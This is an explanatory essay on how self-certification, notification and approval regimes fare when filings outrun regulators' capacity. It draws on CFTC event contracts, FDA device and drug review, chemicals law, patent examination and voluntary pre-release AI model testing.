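# Self-certification when filings outrun the regulator: derivatives, medical devices, chemicals and AI models

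## Who decides that a product may be sold, and what the regulator's silence means

Many laws require a company to deal with a regulator before it sells something new. In the United States, an exchange files papers with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) before it lists a new derivative, a contract whose payout depends on some other price or event. Makers of medical devices file with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and chemical companies file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Governments have recently begun to ask for something similar from the companies that build the most capable AI models. All these arrangements depend on officials who can read only a limited number of filings a year, and the number of filings can grow much faster than the staff.

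When filings outrun the regulator, the result depends first on who decides whether a product may be sold. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the rules and may sell it without the regulator's approval. Under notification, the maker must tell the regulator before selling and wait a set time, during which the regulator may act. Under an approval regime, the maker may not sell the product until the regulator approves it.

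### One product under three laws

Suppose a company develops a smoke alarm with a new kind of sensor. Under self-certification, the company tests the alarm, puts the results in a file, signs a declaration and starts selling it. An official may open the file that week, two years later after a fire, or never. If she finds that the sensor misses slow, smoldering fires, someone will have to recall alarms already installed in people's homes.

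Under a notification law with a 60-day wait, the company files for its alarm on March 1 and may sell it from April 30. The wait gives the regulator a chance to object before any alarms are sold, but it does not require anyone to review the filing. If the regulator's only engineer who understands sensors is busy with other filings, the alarm goes on sale just as it would if she had examined it and found nothing wrong, and customers cannot tell which happened.

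Under an approval law, by contrast, the company cannot sell the alarm if the engineer is too busy to review it by April 30. The delay protects people if the alarm is bad. But if it is better than the alarms now on sale, households go on relying on worse ones, and the company may run out of money while it waits.

### The default rule

The regulator did not act in either of the last two cases. The outcomes differed because of the default rule, which sets what happens if the review time ends before the regulator acts. This rule shapes how a regime fails more than any other feature, because it determines who is harmed when a review is late. The public is exposed to unchecked products if silence permits the sale, while makers and their would-be customers face delays if silence blocks it. Companies are more likely to complain, because a company with a stalled application knows what it has lost,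 while the buyer of an unchecked product usually doesn't know that the review never happened.

Permit law, which governs building and polluting more than selling, has some of the clearest rules on what a regulator's silence means. Under a New York statute that FindLaw reproduces, an applicant whose decision is late may send the department a notice by certified mail. If the department still hasn't decided after five more working days, the applicant has its permit, subject to standard terms. *Rule 215. Permits Deemed Denied* (1976), from the California air-quality district AQMD, instead lets the applicant treat a late decision as a refusal, which it can then appeal.

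Under other laws, when the regulator misses its deadline, the product stays off the market and the regulator must still decide. One is the Toxic Substances Control Act, the US statute on new chemicals. According to the text published by GovInfo, the EPA must normally refund the company's fee if it is late. The FDA faces a milder consequence when it is late with a 510(k), the filing in which a device maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The device still cannot be sold, but according to FDA guidance (2022), the agency sends the maker written feedback on the unresolved topics and an estimated completion date.

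Critics of slow agencies often want a regulator's silence to count as approval. The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank that campaigns for lighter regulation, proposed that the state issue simple permits within 30 days and the most complex within 60 to 90, with automatic approval and a refund whenever an agency missed the deadline. It considered the objection that the federal government might withdraw Michigan's power to issue permits if applicants began to receive them by default, and replied that this would happen only if agencies widely missed their deadlines, which it thought unlikely. The reply is fair for an agency that keeps up with its work, but a default rule matters mainly when agencies are often late, so it has to be judged under those conditions.

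A regulator may finish its review on time and still not know whether the product is safe, and laws treat this case separately from a regulator's silence. If an exchange asks the CFTC to approve a contract, *Voluntary submission of new products for Commission review and approval*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires the Commission to approve it unless its terms violate the law, so the exchange benefits when the Commission is unsure. Under the chemicals statute, by contrast, when the EPA has too little information for a reasoned evaluation, it must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical as far as necessary to protect against unreasonable risk.

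### The review clock

A default rule takes effect only when time runs out, so when it applies depends on how the law counts time. The review clock is the time the regulator has to act on a filing, including any rules for pausing it. For example, the smoke alarm's regulator might send the company a question on day 40 of its 60 days, which stops the clock until the company answers. If the company needs 50 days to run the extra test, the regulator still has 20 days left when the answer arrives. It can decide on June 19, 110 days after the filing, and truthfully report that it met a 60-day deadline.

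The FDA's device clock works much like this. The agency aims to decide 95% of 510(k) filings within 90 "FDA days", which count only the time a filing is under review at the agency. A formal request for more information stops the count, and the maker has up to 180 calendar days to respond. The FDA and the device industry also share a goal for total time, which is an average of 112 calendar days from receipt to decision for filings received in fiscal year 2025. Total time is the better measure of how long devices wait because it includes the time the maker takes to respond.

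Other review periods can be extended or restarted. The EPA may extend its 90-day review by up to 90 more days for good cause, but it must publish its reasons, and the company can challenge them in court. At the CFTC, the review period restarts if an exchange makes a substantive change to its approval request on its own initiative. Such rules sensibly keep a regulator from losing its chance to object because an applicant sent an incomplete file or rewrote it midway. They also give an overloaded regulator a respectable way to gain time, and outsiders cannot easily distinguish a question the reviewer needed to ask from one that mainly delayed the deadline.

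### How real regimes mix the types

Few regimes fit a single type, and their official names can mislead. The CFTC, for example, runs versions of all three. When an exchange certifies its own contract, the Commission must receive the filing by the open of business on the business day before listing, under the eCFR's *Listing products for trading by certification*. For changes to an exchange's rules, another section of the eCFR gives the Commission 10 business days to announce a stay. If it doesn't, the exchange may go ahead. If an exchange chooses to seek approval for a product instead, the Commission has 45 days to review it, plus up to 45 more if the product is novel or complex or the filing is incomplete. If the Commission issues no refusal in that time, the product counts as approved, so "approval" works in practice like notification with a longer wait.

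Medical devices show the opposite mismatch. The 510(k) is officially called a "premarket notification", but the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* states that makers may not market a device until they receive the agency's order. The FDA calls this order a clearance and reserves "approval" for a more demanding procedure, but clearance is a positive decision, so the 510(k) is an approval regime in the sense used here. It also includes some self-certification. Many low- and medium-risk devices are exempt from filing, and a maker that modifies a cleared device judges whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and so needs a new 510(k).

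The premanufacture notice for a new US chemical is likewise a notice in name only. Before Congress amended the law in 2016, the EPA could drop a chemical from review and let it go to market. Since then it has had to make a finding on every notice, as the EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* explains. Companies can also apply for exemptions, such as for chemicals they make in small quantities, and those applications have review periods of 30 to 60 days.

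The European Union chose a lighter process for REACH, its main chemicals regulation. A company registers a substance by submitting a dossier of data, and the European Chemicals Agency has three weeks to check that the dossier is complete. Under Article 20, in the text at REACH Online, the check does not assess the quality or adequacy of the data. The company may start manufacturing or importing the substance unless the agency objects within those three weeks.

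The AI arrangements fit the scheme least well. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can give the government access to certain frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, for up to 30 days before a planned release to other trusted partners. The order states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Commerce Department already had a voluntary testing program, and Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) names Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as participants. Outsiders cannot easily tell how the new framework treats a test that is unfinished when the 30 days end, because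 the White House completed the document in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* was published in September.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they test for severe risks and what they will do when they find them. The state does not approve the framework before a model is released, so the law's effect depends largely on what officials do with the framework afterward. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out the law will matter well beyond the state.

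| Regime | Who certifies or decides | Review clock | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US derivatives listings | The exchange certifies, or asks the CFTC to approve | Filing due one business day before listing; 45 days for an approval request, extendable by 45 | Silence permits the listing on either route |
| 510(k) clearance | The FDA decides whether the device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one | Goal of 90 FDA days for 95% of filings; pauses while the maker answers a formal request | Silence blocks the sale; a decision is still due |
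| US new chemicals | The EPA makes a finding on risk | 90 days, extendable by up to 90 | Silence blocks manufacture; the EPA normally refunds the fee and still owes a finding |
| EU chemical registration | The company supplies the data; the agency checks completeness | Three weeks | Silence permits manufacture or import |
| US pre-release AI testing | The developer decides whether to take part and when to release | Up to 30 days of government access; no mandatory review period | Silence has no legal effect; the developer may release |
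| State AI safety-framework laws (California's SB 53) | The developer writes and publishes its own framework | None before release | No state decision to wait for |

### Why legislatures choose lighter regimes

Speed is the reason companies feel most directly. An event contract is a derivative that pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens, and a contract on next month's election is worthless to an exchange that has to wait 90 days to list it. Exchanges typically choose self-certification, according to the Federal Register's *Provisions Common to Registered Entities* (2024). The approval route also carries a filing fee, while no fee appears in the certification rule. The same concern with speed appears in the opening section of the AI order, which reads, "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation."

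Each full review uses public money and expert time. A regulator that spends them on another near-identical thermometer cannot spend them on a new kind of heart valve. Exempting the thermometer may therefore make the public safer overall, provided that those who wrote the exemption sorted the products correctly by risk.

Another argument for letting the maker decide is that it knows the product best. The company designed the product and ran the tests, and no official will learn as much in 90 days. Approval also relies on the maker's evidence, however. The FDA decides on a 510(k) from the information the maker submits, and it does not typically inspect the factory first. Approval adds a disinterested reviewer with the power to refuse. That reviewer is useful because the company that knows most about a defect also has the most to lose by disclosing it. The maker's better knowledge is therefore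 a reason to leave the decision with it only where something else deters it from hiding defects.

Lighter regimes rely on several things to do that, most obviously penalties. If a false declaration earns a company *g*, the fine is *F* and the chance of detection is *p*, the fine deters a company that cares only about money when *p* × *F* is greater than *g*. With a gain of $2 million and a fine of $10 million, the regulator has to catch more than one false declaration in five. If it catches only one in twenty, the fine has to exceed $40 million, and a small company may go bankrupt instead of paying it.

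Problems can be detected after sale through inspections, the seller's continuing duties or outside scrutiny. The FDA may inspect a device maker's quality system at any time after clearance. Exchanges must monitor trading in their contracts for manipulation, as the CFTC's *Prediction Markets* (2026) sets out. The Commission can also prohibit certain event contracts, such as those on war or assassination, that it finds contrary to the public interest. An exchange must post each certification on its website, where rivals and customers can read it. Even regimes that screen products strictly before sale depend on such controls. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) describes review before sale and regulation afterward as parts of US device law that were meant to work together.

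Reputation works too, but only where buyers can trace a harm to its source. A trader soon learns which exchange settles its contracts badly, but someone who falls ill after twenty years of exposure to several solvents will probably never know which manufacturer to blame.

Recalls and other corrections after sale work best when the harm is reversible. An exchange can delist a contract and return the money, and a company can recall most of its smoke alarms. But no company can recall a persistent chemical from groundwater, or an AI model once outsiders have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. These remedies also require officials to inspect, investigate and prosecute, so a legislature that gives up review before sale to save staff will still need some of those staff afterward.

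## What overload does to review

The staff a regulator needs depends on how many filings arrive and how long each takes to examine. Suppose an agency has 8,000 staff hours a year for reviews, and a full review takes 40 hours. It can complete 200 full reviews a year, which is its review capacity. At first companies send it about 200 filings a year, and it examines them all. Then filings rise to 1,600 a year while the staff stays the same size. Filings can multiply quickly when each one costs little to prepare, as with event contracts.

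The agency would be just as overloaded if it still received 200 filings but each now took 320 hours to examine, perhaps because the products had become more complicated. Either way, it has 8,000 hours to do 64,000 hours of work.

### Fewer reviews, longer waits or thinner reviews

Under a default rule that allows a sale if the regulator doesn't respond, the agency fully reviews 200 filings, or 12.5% of the total. The other 1,400 products reach the market unexamined. Their makers notice no change, since every product still goes on sale on the day the law allows. Outsiders can't see the drop in coverage unless the agency publishes how many reviews it completes.

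Where a company can't sell a product until the agency responds to its filing, every product that reaches the market has had its 40 hours of review, and the shortage of review hours causes delay. The backlog, meaning filings still undecided after their review period has ended, grows by 1,400 a year. If the agency takes filings in order, the last company to file in the first year is 1,400th in line and, at 200 reviews a year, waits seven years. The last company to file in the second year waits fourteen years.

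The queue also outlasts the surge that caused it. If filings fell back to 200 after one year, the agency would complete only as many as it received, so the queue would never shorten and every new applicant would still wait seven years. Doubling the staff at that point would shrink the queue by 200 a year, so clearing it would take seven years.

A legislature may find such waits intolerable and require a decision on every filing within the deadline. The agency then has 5 hours for each. It could report that it examined every filing on time, but a reviewer with 5 hours instead of 40 has to skip something, such as checking the raw test data or looking up similar products that failed.

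| Filings a year | Share fully reviewed, if silence permits sale | Wait for the first year's last filer, if silence blocks sale | Hours per filing, if the agency must decide all on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | No queue | 40 |
| 400 | 50% | 1 year | 20 |
| 800 | 25% | 3 years | 10 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 4 years | 8 |
| 1,600 | 12.5% | 7 years | 5 |
| 3,200 | 6.25% | 15 years | 2.5 |

A small excess of filings does little damage unless products can't be sold until the agency approves them. With 220 filings a year, the agency could fully review 91% of them, or give each about 36 hours, and few people would notice. But under an approval regime, the backlog would grow by 20 filings a year, and after a decade a new applicant would face a one-year wait.

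Real agencies usually mix these responses. An approval agency under pressure might shorten its reviews of familiar products, let difficult reviews run late and send out questions that pause the review clock. The total is still 8,000 hours, so any gain on one measure comes with a loss on another.

### Files in hand and time in review

Outsiders can often estimate how long reviews really take from two published counts. Little's law, a result in queueing theory that John Little proved in 1961, relates them:

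*L* = *λ* × *W*

Here *L* is the average number of files the agency holds, *λ* is the rate at which files arrive and *W* is the average time each one stays. If 200 files arrive a year and each stays three months, the agency holds 50 on average. To see why, imagine the agency pays a dollar a day to store each file. Its yearly bill is the number of files that arrive that year times the average number of days each one stays. It is also the average number of files in storage times 365, so the two products must be equal.

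Little's law can be used to work out how long filings wait in total when the review clock pauses. Suppose an agency receives 400 filings a year, has a steady 600 pending and reports that it decides within 90 days. The average filing must then be pending for 600 ÷ 400 = 1.5 years. Both figures can be true if the 90 days leave out the time companies spend answering questions. If each filing took 90 days in total, the agency would have only about 99 pending, so at any moment the clock is stopped for roughly 500 of the 600.

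Little's law describes long-run averages when the number of pending files stays roughly level. In the overloaded approval regime the backlog keeps growing, so the seven-year wait comes instead from dividing the backlog by the completion rate. A growing backlog is an early warning of longer waits. Statistics on completed reviews can look respectable for years after new applicants have begun to face much longer waits, because they cover only filings that have reached the front of the line.

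Queues also form when filings are below capacity, because filings arrive unevenly and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest textbook model, with one desk, random arrivals and reviews of randomly varying length, the average time from filing to decision, in years, is 1 ÷ (annual capacity − annual filings). With capacity for 200 reviews a year, the average is about a week at 150 filings, five weeks at 190 and six months at 198. An agency with just enough staff for the expected number of filings would therefore have long queues even if the forecast were correct.

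### When a false certification pays

Overload can also change what companies file. Suppose companies certify their own products, and the agency reviews 200 randomly chosen filings a year and catches every false certification among them. The fine is five times what the company gains by certifying falsely, as in the earlier example of a false declaration.

Suppose a regulator can review 200 filings, and a company that would gain $1 million from a false certification will be fined $5 million if its filing is reviewed. Cheating pays when the chance of review falls below one in five, which happens when there are more than 1,000 filings. At 1,600 filings, the chance is 12.5% and the expected fine is $625,000.

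More generally, deterrence fails when the number of filings exceeds *N* = *C* × *d* × *F* ÷ *g*, where *C* is the number of reviews, *d* is the share of false certifications that a review catches, *F* is the fine and *g* is the gain from a false certification. If reviews catch 60% of false certifications, the threshold drops from 1,000 filings to 600.

Once cheating pays, the added false filings lower the chance of review and make cheating safer. Suppose honest companies submit 900 filings a year, the chance of review is 22%, and nobody cheats. If honest filings rise to 1,100, the chance falls to 18%, cheating starts to pay, and companies submit another 500 false filings. The total of 1,600 lowers the chance to 12.5%. Even if honest filings then return to 900, the total is still 1,400 and the chance is only 14%, so cheating still pays. To stop it, the agency would have to complete more than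 280 reviews a year or raise the fine above seven times the gain from cheating.

The same arithmetic gives one argument for thin reviews. If the agency spends 5 hours on each of the 1,600 filings, it deters cheating as long as a 5-hour review catches more than one false certification in five. The share it catches depends on how well companies can hide the defect, which varies between products.

This model leaves out a good deal. Many companies would certify honestly even if cheating paid, so the thousand-and-first filing would not make a whole industry start cheating. Lawsuits, recalls and lost customers add to the fine and raise the threshold, while courts sometimes reduce fines, which lowers it. Companies also don't know the true chance of review, and one well-publicized case may frighten them more than it should. The agency can also do better than choosing filings at random if it can tell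 which ones are riskier.

Omitting honest mistakes is more serious. A maker that sincerely believes its sensor works will certify it whatever the fine, and if its own tests missed the defect, an outside reviewer may be the only person who could find it before sale. Deterrence doesn't prevent these mistakes, so falling review coverage would matter even in an industry where nobody cheats.

Long waits in an approval regime also lead some companies to give up, which slows the growth of the queue. But a small firm with a good product and little cash may give up sooner than a large firm with a mediocre one.

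### Patent examiners with less time

Arithmetic cannot show how much review quality falls when reviewers have less time. The largest body of evidence comes from the US Patent Office, whose examiners decide whether inventions deserve a patent. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012.

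An examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application, including searching for earlier inventions and exchanging arguments with the applicant. The office sets the expected hours by technical field and pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by roughly 10 to 15%. A junior examiner (GS-7) had 45.1 hours for an application on artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and a senior examiner (GS-14) had 23.4. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, they had 19.7 and 10.2 hours.

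Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with herself before and after promotions, because lenient examiners might be more likely to be promoted or to stay, which would skew a comparison of senior with junior examiners. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so a promoted examiner does not start receiving better inventions. Examiners also get pay raises that leave their hours unchanged, which helped to separate the effect of time from that of money.

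Grant rates rose with every promotion. An examiner's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7, compared with an overall rate of 68% for the office. Controlling for years of experience reduced the difference to 10.3 points. Having roughly half as much time per application was thus associated with 10 to 19 more grants per 100 applications. Within a grade, grant rates eventually fell as the years passed, possibly because examiners were learning to write better refusals, and then jumped again at the next promotion.

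An examiner who refuses an invention as obvious usually has to piece together several earlier documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them, which takes longer than other refusals. Between pay grades GS-7 and GS-14, obviousness fell by 5 percentage points as a share of all grounds for rejection. Examiners also supplied a smaller share of the earlier inventions cited in the patents they granted, which suggests that they searched less.

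Senior examiners seem to grant more patents partly by letting weaker applications through. Frakes and Wasserman studied about 172,000 US patents whose applicants had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents granted by senior examiners at grade GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those granted by junior examiners at GS-7, against an average of 44%. A foreign refusal does not prove that the American grant was wrong, but if junior examiners had been too strict and senior examiners had simply become better at recognizing good inventions, the senior examiners' patents should have done better abroad.

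Shortage of time fits the details better than lighter supervision, because it explains why the most laborious kind of refusal declined most. Lighter supervision is still a possible explanation, since the last two promotions let examiners sign some or all of their own decisions. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, when formal oversight stayed the same. The study could not rule out that supervisors had relaxed informally.

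Hurried examiners erred toward granting patents because the law presumes that an invention deserves one. An examiner who cannot state a reason for refusal must grant the patent, and a grant needs almost no written justification. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship reviews, reports that applicants were no more likely to appeal refusals by examiners who were short of time. So time pressure does not seem to have led examiners to wrongly refuse more patents.

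Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the patent office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time for each application as GS-7 examiners get. On a fixed budget, though, the office would complete fewer reviews if each took longer, and inventors would wait longer. Because a backlog is easier to see and measure than the quality of review, managers may cut review time further than the public would want.

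The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that more thorough examination might not be worth its cost, since few patents matter enough to reach a court. Frakes and Wasserman later estimated, according to Jotwell, that giving examiners more time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in the costs of obtaining and litigating patents. That estimate depends on the earlier finding that hurried examiners grant patents they should refuse. If it is right, leaving mistakes to the courts can cost more than preventing them, even where the courts can undo them.

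### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The research on drugs concerns a regulator rushing to meet deadlines. In the two decades before 1992, the FDA reviewed new drugs without time limits. Congress then allowed it to collect fees from drug companies and hire more staff, in return for deciding nine in ten applications on time. The deadline was six months for priority drugs and 12 months, later cut to 10, for ordinary ones. If the FDA missed these goals, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

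In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's review deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials challenged the robustness of the finding in a reply published that year. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the question with a longer sample in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012).

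FDA review deadlines changed the timing of drug approvals. A priority drug still under review in its sixth month was about eight times as likely to be approved that month as one in its fourth month, and about twelve times as likely as one in its eighth. Before 1992 there was no such peak in approvals. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the peak for those drugs moved with it.

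The researchers then followed 337 drugs after approval. They adjusted for the disease each drug treated, its novelty, its priority status, the company's experience and the year of submission. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times higher odds than other drugs of later getting a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 6.9 times higher odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. They also had more safety alerts. Companies discontinued dosage forms of these drugs somewhat more often, but that difference could easily have been chance.

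These estimates are imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn. The standard error on the withdrawal figure is compatible with odds anywhere from about 1.5 to 32 times as high. Carpenter and colleagues repeated the analysis after matching deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times, and none of their checks produced a significant result in the opposite direction. But matching can only balance traits that researchers have recorded. A drug that worries reviewers may take until the deadline and later prove dangerous, and a longer review might not have prevented the harm.

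A later study by FDA staff reached a different conclusion. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, searched the original reviews for signs that could have predicted later trouble. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, they examined more than 200 drugs, of which 11 were withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 received new boxed warnings. The time between approval and the FDA's goal date predicted neither outcome. The staff concluded that reviewers probably could not have detected these problems before the drugs went on sale. But with only 11 withdrawals, the study could have missed even a large effect, so it weakens the case against deadlines without refuting it.

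Regulators also seem to hurry when no deadline requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that 18.6% of drug approvals in a sample from the US, Europe and East Asia came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also bunched at month-ends and before national holidays. Drugs approved at these times had more reported adverse effects, and the difference was larger in Decembers that followed a slow year. The drugs did not appear more complex, and American companies had not timed their applications to land in December. Cohen, Gurun and Li suggest that officials like to finish pending work before these dates.

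Reports of adverse effects are a rough measure of safety because widely used drugs generate more of them, so the US analysis included a check that controlled for usage. Cohen and colleagues caution that faster approval may help patients overall if regulators are normally too strict. Even so, strictness that varies with the date is hard to defend. These results also make the original deadline finding more plausible.

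An overloaded regulator that rushes its reviews may approve the same products but attach worse conditions to them. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2003 survey by government inspectors, in which FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications. The inspectors also described a rush to finish drug labels at the end of reviews. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an outside advisory committee, where experts often discuss the label. The FDA might therefore approve a drug that it would have approved anyway, but with the wrong dose or a missing warning.

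### How far patents and drugs resemble other reviews

Which way a hurried reviewer errs probably depends on who has to prove what. At the CFTC, doubt favors the exchange, so a shortage of time should favor it too, as it does patent applicants. A busy device reviewer can respond to a weak 510(k) by asking for more information, so some of the pressure results in delays. At the EPA, doubt leads to restrictions, so haste might produce some that reviewers with more time would have found unnecessary.

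Neither body of research covers an overload as large as the one in the model. Patent examiners lost about half their time per application over several promotions and gained experience as they did, so we cannot infer from their results what happens when 40 hours become 5. The drug studies mainly measure the effect of deadlines and do not isolate rising volume. The FDA received only 100 to 150 new drug applications a year, some with 100,000 pages, and the law that imposed the deadlines also paid for more reviewers.

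Patent review is the closer comparison when individual reviewers handle many fairly routine filings under a quota. Drug review is closer when a team examines a few complicated products against a deadline, so it is the better guide to government testing of a new AI model before its planned release. Carpenter and colleagues expect their findings to apply widely and mention medical devices as one possible case. But the FDA rushed because lateness could cost it money. An agency that faces no penalty for missing a deadline can leave a filing unread if the product may be sold when the agency doesn't respond.

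These studies support the effect of thin review more strongly than the deterrence threshold. They measured how officials behaved under pressure, and none tested whether companies submitted worse products because they expected less scrutiny. A patent applicant with a weak invention normally risks a refusal and some legal fees, a much smaller deterrent than a fine of five times the gain.

Researchers also need something to check a regulator's decisions against. Frakes and Wasserman had decisions from two foreign patent offices, and the drug researchers had years of reports from doctors and patients. Where no other regulator examines the same product and the harm takes decades to appear, as with some chemicals, cursory reviews could do as much damage or more without leaving enough evidence to measure it.

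## Derivatives that exchanges list on their own certification

Exchanges in the United States have certified their own derivatives for about 25 years, and for most of that time the CFTC had few event contracts to review. The number jumped in 2025, but no queue formed because exchanges can list a contract if the CFTC doesn't object. Critics disagree about whether the CFTC could not keep up or did not want to object.

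### From approval to certification

Before 2000, an exchange needed approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for each new contract. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 let exchanges certify contracts themselves instead, according to *Prediction Markets and Regulation by Non-Enforcement*, an essay on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. The CFTC says exchanges listed a few event contracts between 1992 and 2008, on such things as regional insured property losses, bankruptcies and temperature swings.

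Congress tightened control slightly in 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act gave the Commission the power to prohibit event contracts on public-interest grounds. The power covers contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming, and the Commission can add similar activities by rule. The Commission wrote this power into Regulation 40.11 in 2011.

### One business day, ten business days, ninety days

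Under Regulation 40.2, an exchange must file its certification at least one business day before listing a contract, along with the contract's terms and a concise explanation of why it complies with the law. Staff may ask for more information. The Commission may stay a listing, but only while it pursues a case over a false certification or a petition to change the contract's terms. One business day is too short to examine a difficult contract, so any serious review has to happen after trading begins.

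An exchange may have to wait longer to change its procedure for settling disputes than to launch a new kind of bet, because rule changes have the longer waiting period of 10 business days.

The special review for event contracts under Regulation 40.11 lasts 90 days, and the Commission can extend it only if the exchange agrees. The statute does not require the exchange to suspend trading during the review. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule proposed in June, explains that the Commission can request a suspension and the exchange decides whether to comply. A contract on Sunday's football game will have paid out long before a 90-day review ends. If the Commission prohibits a longer contract, it expects the exchange to cancel the contract and refund the purchase price and fees. Traders would still lose any gains they had not yet cashed in and any protection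 they had bought against the event.

### From five contracts a year to 1,600

From 2006 to 2020, exchanges listed about five event contracts a year, according to the CFTC's March 2026 notice on prediction markets. They listed 131 in 2021 and about as many each year through 2024, then certified about 1,600 in 2025. The agency's June proposal gives the 2021 figure as more than 220, but on either count, filings rose at least sevenfold by 2025.

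Sports reportedly make up more than 85% of trading volume on Kalshi, a leading prediction market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*. Total volume on CFTC-registered prediction markets exceeded $25 billion in 2025. The futures market the agency oversees is far larger, with a notional value of around $31 trillion, but the work of reviewing a contract does not depend on how much money trades in it.

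New exchanges add to the CFTC's workload because each will submit its own certifications. In the year before the June proposal, the CFTC handled 28 applications to open exchanges or swap trading facilities. It had approved seven, and 21 were still pending.

At the 2025 rate, exchanges file about six event-contract certifications every business day. If each took 40 hours to review, as the earlier model assumes, they would occupy about 36 full-time reviewers. The true figure could be well below that, because a filing that copies an earlier one might take an hour, though a new kind of contract on an obscure event might take weeks.

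Meanwhile, the CFTC seems to have lost staff. *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* (Shaw, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that industry-connected officials at the agency "shrunk its work force" and purged career staff. If so, the shortage of reviewers is partly the result of policy, which makes it harder to separate overload from unwillingness as explanations.

The Commission's leadership has also shrunk. Congress designed it for five members, and Lothian (2026), in *The CFTM's One-Man Rule Is an Affront to Markets and Democracy*, criticized its shift to control by a single leader. A single leader can vote quickly but can study only a limited number of contracts.

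### One certification, many contracts

The number of filings understates the number of products. According to a CFTC proposal, one of the largest prediction markets listed a daily average of about 1,600 event contracts in April 2025 and 162,000 a year later. The later figure is roughly a hundred times the number of certifications that all exchanges filed in 2025. The same proposal counts just over 8,000 contracts trading in May 2026, so the agency evidently uses the word "contract" for units of very different sizes.

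Such ratios are possible because an exchange can certify a template with blanks in it. For example, it could certify the question "Will this person say this word at this event?" once and then fill in the blanks thousands of times. A template saves everyone work when the variants carry the same risk. Whether Chicago reaches 80 degrees tomorrow raises the same issues as whether it reaches 81. But a bet on a word in a minor athlete's interview carries a different risk from a bet on a word in a president's televised address, because the athlete could say the word and have a friend collect. Someone who reads only the template can't tell which of these bets the exchange will list.

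CFTC staff addressed overly broad contract specifications in a March 2026 letter, and the Commission took up the point in its June proposal. It warned that such specifications may prevent an exchange from fully explaining why its contracts comply and the agency from checking the explanation. A general description of the contract type would not be enough for contracts that might involve one of the listed activities, such as gaming or war. The Commission expected its staff to ask for more information if an exchange submitted only a general description.

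Later notices dealt with particular kinds of filing. In August, staff noted more deficiencies in filings for programs that reward people for trading event contracts, according to Law360's *CFTC Flags Lapses In Event Contract Filings On Incentives*. In September, the agency told exchanges to deal with the heightened risk of manipulation before listing bets on whether someone will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*.

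Sending a warning to every exchange takes much less work than doing thousands of individual reviews, and it may improve filings from exchanges that want to comply. It has less effect on an exchange that expects nobody to check. Templates also make the workload harder to track, because the number of filings can level off while the variety of contracts they cover keeps growing.

### Did the Commission object to any of them?

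In August 2026, Terry Duffy, chairman of the exchange operator CME Group, questioned the long review of CME's planned futures on computing power when Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*). He also said the Commission had opposed none of 2,500 self-certifications since January 2025.

The only evidence for the total is Duffy's statement, and he runs a competitor of the prediction markets, but the figure is plausible. If he counted only event contracts, subtracting the 1,600 from 2025 leaves about 900 for 2026 up to August, a slightly slower pace than the year before.

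The CFTC's own history supports the figure of zero, at least for formal reviews. By June 2026 it had conducted three 90-day reviews since adopting Regulation 40.11, and none began in the period Duffy described. The CFTC prohibited contracts from the exchange Nadex in 2012. Another exchange, ErisX, withdrew its contracts in 2021. In 2023 the CFTC prohibited Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress, and Kalshi then won in court.

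The Commission encourages exchanges to discuss doubtful contracts with staff before certifying them, so the count of formal reviews leaves out contracts that exchanges drop after those discussions. The Commission may also be getting stricter. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that in November it was examining whether Kalshi had properly notified it of some proposed contracts. Kalshi said that the Commission had flagged weather-related submissions, and Politico reported that charges could come soon.

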